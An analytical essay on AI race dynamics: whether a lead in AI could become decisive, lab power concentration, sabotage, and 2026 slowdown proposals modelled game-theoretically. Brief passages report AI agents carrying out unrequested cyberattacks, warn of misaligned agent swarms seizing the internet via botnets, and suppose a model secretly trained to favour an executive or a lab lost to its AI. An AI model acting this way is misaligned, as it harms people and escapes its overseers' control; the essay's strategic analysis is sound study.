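Anthropic's safeguards also lower its public scores slightly, because outside testers could evaluate Fable 5 but not the less restricted Mythos 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of tasks. Opus 4.8 scores only about five points lower than Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, so these substitutions probably lower Fable 5's score by less than half a point on most tests. The loss could be larger where testers count a refusal as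 a failure.

Distillation is harder to adjust for. It can quickly raise a follower's scores on the kinds of tasks the leader's outputs cover. Some of that gain is real capability, so it belongs in any measure of the gap. But it lasts only while the leader keeps offering its best models to the public. In Gan's calibration, ending all diffusion increased the final lag from five months to 19. The gaps from 2024 to 2026 were stable while leaders sold most of what they built, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if a leader stopped.

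## Would a wider lead be decisive, and what could undo it?

A lead is decisive if its holder could dominate all its rivals, whether or not it tries to. Being far ahead in capability isn't enough. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but in mid-1947 it had only about 13, and it never gained control over the Soviet Union. The 100-fold income gap in Sytsma's RAND model might not be decisive either, because a much poorer rival with nuclear missiles could still deter an attack.

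### From better AI to power

To dominate, a leader would have to use its AI to build factories or weapons, launch cyberattacks, or gain political influence in ways its rivals couldn't resist, and do so before they caught up. In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones, and the top two American labs were nearly level. Nobody knows how quickly a leader could do this with advanced AI, but past projects give a rough baseline.

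| Step | Past example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying more AI | xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre | 4 months |
| Cyberattack | The NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017 | Hours, after months of preparation |
| New weapon | The Manhattan Project developed the atomic bomb | 3 years |
| Military production | Ford built its Willow Run plant and reached one bomber an hour | 3 years |
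| Chip production | TSMC built its first factory in Arizona and began volume production | About 3½ years |

The time it takes to gain political control varies too much for a single example to be representative. A coup can succeed in a day, but winning power through elections and lobbying usually takes years.

At these speeds, a six-month lead leaves time only for data centres, cyberattacks and coups. Cyberattacks are the most immediate worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it wouldn't give anyone command of a rival's army. To disarm a nuclear power, whoever leads in AI would also have to find its submarines and intercept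 its missiles, which takes a lot of physical equipment.

AI would presumably shorten the slower steps. The outcome would then depend on how much physical production grows during the lag. Suppose both sides have robots that build more robots, and the leader starts six months earlier. The leader would have about 1.4 times as many robots as the follower if the number doubles every year, and 64 times as many if it doubles every month. Unless the leader finds a shortcut through cyberattacks or politics, a six-month lead in software is therefore unlikely to be decisive until factories can also grow very quickly.

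### Can one project get far enough ahead?

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that no single project is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, Hanson pointed out that farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, yet trade and copying spread the gains widely. He also sees intelligence as a large collection of skills that improve through many small innovations. Any one project makes only a few of these innovations, so a project that cut itself off from those made elsewhere would probably fall behind.

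Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 team, accepted much of this argument but not its conclusion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he assumed that AI progress would be gradual, or what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage.

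Kokotajlo argues from military history that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 times as fast, a lead of 3 years should give the same advantage as 30 years did, and if it becomes 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 years should be enough.

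A project could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. It would then know more than any rival without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which answers part of Hanson's case. Kokotajlo also expected that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, and that investors would let AI companies go years without a profit. He thinks one AI project leaks far less than a whole economy, such as Britain's, which tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home.

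On this conversion, the six-month American lead over China equals 5 to 50 years of industrial-era progress. It reaches the 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. The historical comparison is also shaky because military power depends on supply chains. If the German army of 1939 had been sent back to 1910, it would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts.

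Rivals could also unite against the leader and refuse to share their own work. Kokotajlo replied that AI research would be harder to pool than trade would be, because so much of it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That reply is weaker if AIs do most of the research, since models and code are much easier for a coalition to share than people are.

A few months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained a more serious mistake he had found: he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose every project gains 100 ideas a year, and the leader also has 300 secret ones, so it is three years ahead. If the pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas.

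The effect is strongest when most progress is public. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources, faster progress helps its followers almost as much, and its lead in time shrinks greatly. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the lead in time stays the same and the lead in ideas grows, as in the earlier example of two isolated labs. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is distributed, which is much closer to Hanson's view.

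One reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". The distinction matters because the capability gap can grow while the lead in time shrinks. Both measures seem relevant. The capability gap probably matters more in a contest between two AIs, such as a cyberattack. But a leader that has to build factories needs time.

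The review also distinguishes companies from countries. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it might take over the government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery". He guessed that having 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage.

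### Influence inside a lab or country

Automated research could concentrate power even if no lab got far ahead. Labs now depend on hundreds of researchers, who can object to a decision, resign or talk to journalists. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. If most of a lab's researchers were AIs, it might never face such a petition.

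With fewer people checking each model, an executive could more easily train one to secretly favour the executive's interests. If governments and companies then used the model for important decisions, that executive would have influence far beyond the lab. Competition alone could push a lab to bypass its staff, even if nobody had bad intentions at the start, because people are slower and more expensive than AI. A government could also seize a highly automated lab more easily, because it would need fewer employees to cooperate.

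Concentration could be lower for several reasons. AI makes each remaining employee more productive, which might at first lead labs to hire more people. Labs could also use AI to audit decisions and report wrongdoing, although this works only if the AI is trustworthy. Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These evaluators can tell the public what is happening inside a lab, but they can't replace hundreds of people whose work the lab needs.

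Controlling a leading lab also doesn't mean controlling the world, and whoever controls the lab could lose it to a government, a rival executive or the AI itself.

### Theft, sabotage and government control

Stealing a model's weights can close much of a capability gap immediately, but it doesn't give the thief the leader's chips or the knowledge needed to build the next model. Soviet spies obtained much of the American bomb design by 1945, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the nuclear material. A shortage of chips could delay a thief in the same way, and the gap could widen again once the leader improved its security, as it does in AI 2027.

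Sabotage can stop the leader's progress, although it doesn't help the follower make any. Fudenberg and Koh point to two proposals, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025 and by the AI Futures Project in 2026, in which the United States and China sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Attacking a data centre requires far less skill than matching the leader's AI, and the largest ones are hard to hide. But an attack could start a war, and the threat works only if the rival notices a breakthrough in time. In Gan's earlier calibration, an attack would also have to halt the leader for about 12 months for a follower six months behind to catch up.

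Governments can act much faster. An export-control order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 can end a company's lead in the market but leave its country's lead almost intact, because the models and chips stay where they are. If a government instead took over the leading lab, or gave it its rivals' chips, the lab's lead would grow, but the company would no longer decide how to use it.

### The slowdowns of late 2026

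A leader can also choose to give up part of its lead. Amodei argued in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought even an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

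In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) announced two steps Anthropic would take alone. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and protect its weights from theft. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier lab to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the training delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

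These steps would delay dangerous AI by much less time than they last. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so a model trained in January can use better methods than one trained in November.

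The waiting periods would have a larger effect. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated it separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both sets of estimates assume the wait applies throughout the takeoff.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
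|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Both estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait would add far less time than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

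A lab that waits alone slows its own progress slightly. If the leader's progress multiplier doubles every year, as in the earlier example, research tools that are 14 days older make its software progress about 3% slower, and tools that are 60 to 90 days older make it 11% to 16% slower.

The six-week training delay could hurt Anthropic commercially more than it improves safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At the recent pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks is worth about 1.6 points, which could easily decide whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead. But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of the post wondered whether the company would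 have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

Critics disagree about whether a leader should stop without waiting for others. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would total only 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

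Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Both views could be right, because a lead of 6 to 12 months is enough for a few months of safety work but not for several years.

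Rivals also can't rely much on voluntary delays. After labs slowed down temporarily in September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose shared, evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

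The suggested measure is perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A shared cap would let followers catch up to the leader on this measure and then hold everyone at the same level, but the leader could still get ahead in other ways. Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a cap based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

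Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% as fast as the open weight frontier* offers some evidence for that objection. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading labs, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because labs would put more effort into kinds of training the cap didn't restrict.

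OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing perplexity gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. That openness could also make a slowdown easier to sustain.

### Why hidden progress undermines a pact

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can each advance at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns e^(αA − βB), where α is greater than β, so both firms earn more if they advance equally.

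Suppose two equal firms start at the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, but they run a constant risk of disaster λ. If both advance only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no risk. With a discount rate of r, the two options are worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) and 1/(r − g(α − β)),

as multiples of current profit. Pacing is therefore better for both firms when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). For example, if racing would make profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, pacing is better when the disaster rate is above 10% a year.

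The firms might still race at intermediate levels of risk, where racing and pacing are both equilibria, so neither firm gains by changing course alone. The risk depends on the more capable firm, so a follower that slows down loses profit without making anyone safer. Racing stops being an equilibrium only at high risk, because a firm that gets ahead would then rather wait for safety or its rival to catch up.

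A pact is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy it. If the safe pace is half of full speed and deployment comes after a three-month delay, a cheating firm can gain a lead equal to a month and a half of full-speed progress before its rival sees anything. A six-month delay doubles that lead to three months.

This probably understates the temptation to cheat, because both firms have the same top speed in the model, however capable they are. If the hidden AI also sped up research, the cheater would gain even more. Regularly published perplexity scores would help only if they covered unreleased AI models.

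### What makes labs race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models the incentive to race among three labs that each choose how much of their compute to spend on capabilities research. If they all choose 50%, the takeoff lasts 18 months, as in Gan's other model, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The 75% is also an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, not an estimate. If the labs instead followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

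That rule would be close to a pause. Each lab's total compute doubles every six months, so by Gan's formula, labs would have to cut capabilities research from 50% of their compute to about 0.06% to stretch the takeoff to 69 months.

The labs in the model race because they want their profits sooner, because each counts only a third of the danger it adds, and because arriving first improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan compares these motives by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks over the whole takeoff, for a lab to accept it. If impatience were the only motive, a 0.25% reduction would be enough. Because each lab counts only a third of the danger, it would need a 0.75% reduction. At racing speed, another month's delay would reduce the hazard by 8.3%, so the labs would choose to slow down if there were no prize.

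The prize's large role is partly built in, since Gan set its strength to make the labs choose 50%. Its role also depends on the assumed danger. The prize explains 65% of the extra chance of catastrophe from racing if the chance at full speed is 75%, but 44% if that chance is 25%. Both figures are averages over the two orders in which one could remove the prize and the shared hazard. Still, the mechanism suggests that belief in lead amplification can do harm even if the hypothesis is wrong, because the more labs expect a small lead to become decisive, the more they expect to gain from arriving first.

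Complete openness would remove this incentive in the model. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real labs publish late and keep some results private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals.

If one lab slows down alone, it achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partially. Gan also expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each lab still has as much to gain from going faster as it did before.
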